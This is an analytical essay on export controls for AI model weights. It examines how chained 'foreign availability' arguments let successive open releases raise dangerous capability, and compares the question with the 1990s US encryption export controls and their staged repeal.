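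A strong reply to worries about misuse is that most individuals lack the skill, money or materials to do much damage with a model, and those who have them can often get around the safeguards on closed models anyway. Many people also use open models through hosting companies, because large models are expensive to run. Truth on the Market argues that officials should rely more on the companies that provide access. Hosting companies can watch for misuse, but someone planning harm has an obvious reason to run a private copy, so monitoring would catch careless users more often than determined ones.

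### When each release cites the last

Availability arguments usually concern one product. With model weights they can form a chain, as each developer compares its model with the last one anyone published.

On CAISI's ability scale, an 80-point lead multiplies the odds of completing a task by about 1.6. Suppose an open model completes some dangerous task 5 per cent of the time, and five developers in turn each publish a model 80 points better than the last. The success rate rises to 7.7 per cent, then 11.7, 17.3, 24.9 and 34.5. No single release adds as much as ten percentage points, but together they raise the rate almost sevenfold.

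Ordinary testing would miss most of these small steps. On a test as short as OpenAI's, which has 52 questions, chance would usually hide the difference between one model and the next, but the difference between the first and last models would almost certainly show. Wallace and colleagues warned about small steps, although their own argument for release relied partly on one such step.

Each developer in the chain is right about its own step. By the time the fifth one decides, people can already download a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, and the rate stays at a quarter if that developer holds back. It would still be wrong to conclude that nobody did anything important. Comparing the fifth model with what people could download before the chain began would show the whole change, but it would also blame the fifth developer for what the other four did. A developer who reports only this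 comparison, or only the one with models already available, gives an incomplete account.

American computer companies similarly helped create the availability that officials then cited. But the 1979 test guarded against this by counting only foreign sources, so IBM could not make a computer count as available under the law by selling many of them.

The newer tests lack that safeguard. The 2025 weights rule counted American releases, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss partly with its own o3. Counting domestic releases makes sense because a file on a public website can do the same damage whoever put it there. But it also lets companies subject to the same government take turns raising the baseline, without any official ever deciding that the total increase is acceptable.

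Chinese and American developers can also cite each other's releases to justify their own. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and according to Sharma, independent measures put it within one generation of the leading American models. An American developer could now publish slightly better weights and call the difference marginal, and a Chinese developer could then do the same.

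U.S. law required the President to begin negotiations promptly when he had reason to believe that a controlled product might soon become available abroad and that talks could prevent it. Congress treated future availability as something governments might stop, whereas a developer who cites a rival's next release to justify releasing model weights treats it as settled.

### The encryption precedent

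American officials have tried before to control files that anyone could copy, when they restricted exports of encryption software. This software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until 1996 the State Department controlled nearly all encryption as a weapon and usually allowed exports only with keys of up to 40 bits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

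In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list. The arms export law had no foreign availability test, but the 1979 Act did, so the move would have given software companies a new right to claim that foreign products made the controls pointless. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) exempted encryption from that test, so Commerce could consider foreign availability but did not have to act on it.

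His stated reasons were that exports could harm the country "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" and that nobody could examine the facts about availability in public or in court without revealing classified information.

The order does not explain the first reason, but it makes sense if widespread use matters more than whether a product exists somewhere. A spy or a drug trafficker could probably find a strong foreign program. But most people use whatever comes with their computer, and if that included strong encryption, police and intelligence agencies would lose access to far more messages. In *The Encryption Debate*, Best (1998) told Congress that such worries were likely to influence its decision despite the secrecy surrounding them. The second reason is harder to accept. It may have been true, but exporters had to take the government's word on a question that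 companies could partly answer by checking product catalogues.

Commerce also controlled encryption software that was already public. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a printed book of source code (the program as a person writes it) needed no licence, while the same code on a diskette did. Officials reserved the option to control print that a machine could scan. They justified the difference by saying they controlled what the software did, not the ideas in it. The 2025 rule on weights instead exempted anything published.

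The controls did not last. The restrictions fell away in stages over about three years:

| Date | What companies could export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Keys of 40 bits | State Department approval |
| December 1996 | Keys of 56 bits, for two years | A commitment to products that let officials with legal authority read the messages |
| May 1997 | Any length, for financial transactions | One review |
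| 1998 | Keys of 56 bits, except to embargoed countries | One review, with no such commitment |
| January 2000 | Any length to non-government buyers, and retail products to anyone, outside seven countries | Usually one review |

The last of these changes, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), also ended the attempt to control open-source code. Developers could publish it without review after sending the government a copy or the internet address. Exports to the seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism remained banned, but officials said that posting code where anyone could download it would not count as knowingly exporting it there. That was sensible, since publishers cannot control who downloads their code, but officials were in effect admitting that the embargo did not apply to published code in practice.

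Foreign availability was one of several pressures on the encryption controls. Software companies had argued that strong foreign products were spreading, that building separate versions for Americans and everyone else was impractical, and that the controls kept good encryption from legitimate users. Some courts treated source code as speech, which the Constitution protects. In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on speech, but it later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The Congressional Research Service does not single out any of these pressures as the cause.

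Officials still did not apply the legal test for foreign availability, but they took availability into account by freeing "retail" products, meaning widely available ones. The factors they listed for identifying these products were how the product worked, how many copies companies sold and through which channels, whether buyers could modify it, and how much support it needed. Commerce had told GAO in 1999 that deciding which computers were "widely available" was a matter of judgment, but within months the same bureau had written criteria for software.

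*Because We Can* (Weeraman, 2026) compares US export controls on encryption with restrictions on AI models. Weeraman recalls a T-shirt printed with the full source code of an encryption program written in Germany, where American law did not treat it as a weapon. Strong encryption was already available abroad, Weeraman argues, so the controls bound only American sellers and their foreign customers, and the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models was the same reflex. Weeraman concedes that some of today's worries are real.

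Model weights differ from encryption in how easily other countries can produce them and in the harm they can do. One good programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, and the code was short enough to print on a T-shirt, so foreign encryption was bound to spread. Making powerful weights takes thousands of chips as well as knowledge, so the foreign supply depends on a few companies and on governments that may stop them. Encryption also mostly protects its users, and its main harm to the government was lost intelligence.

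Others compare the models with chips instead. A writer in Lawfare accepts that controls on a model with strong hacking abilities could be justifiable, but calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", because the gap with China narrowed while they were in force. The article cites, among other evidence, the Chinese share of traffic on OpenRouter, which rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Price explains part of that rise, and the article says only that the controls may have hastened it. A writer in Just Security thinks controls can gain time but cannot decide who leads in AI once open releases and adaptations spread everywhere. BIS said in 2025 that it wanted to gain time, so it and the Just Security writer may not disagree much about weights.

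Access to a closed model over the internet fits neither precedent well. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that officials built the export rules around the transfer of an identifiable item, and that it is unclear whether the export is the weights, each answer or the ability itself. In June, Anthropic made an availability argument, saying that other models on the market could do what had alarmed the government. Commerce had not published its letter, so outsiders could not test that claim against the government's reasons, a problem software companies also had in 1996.
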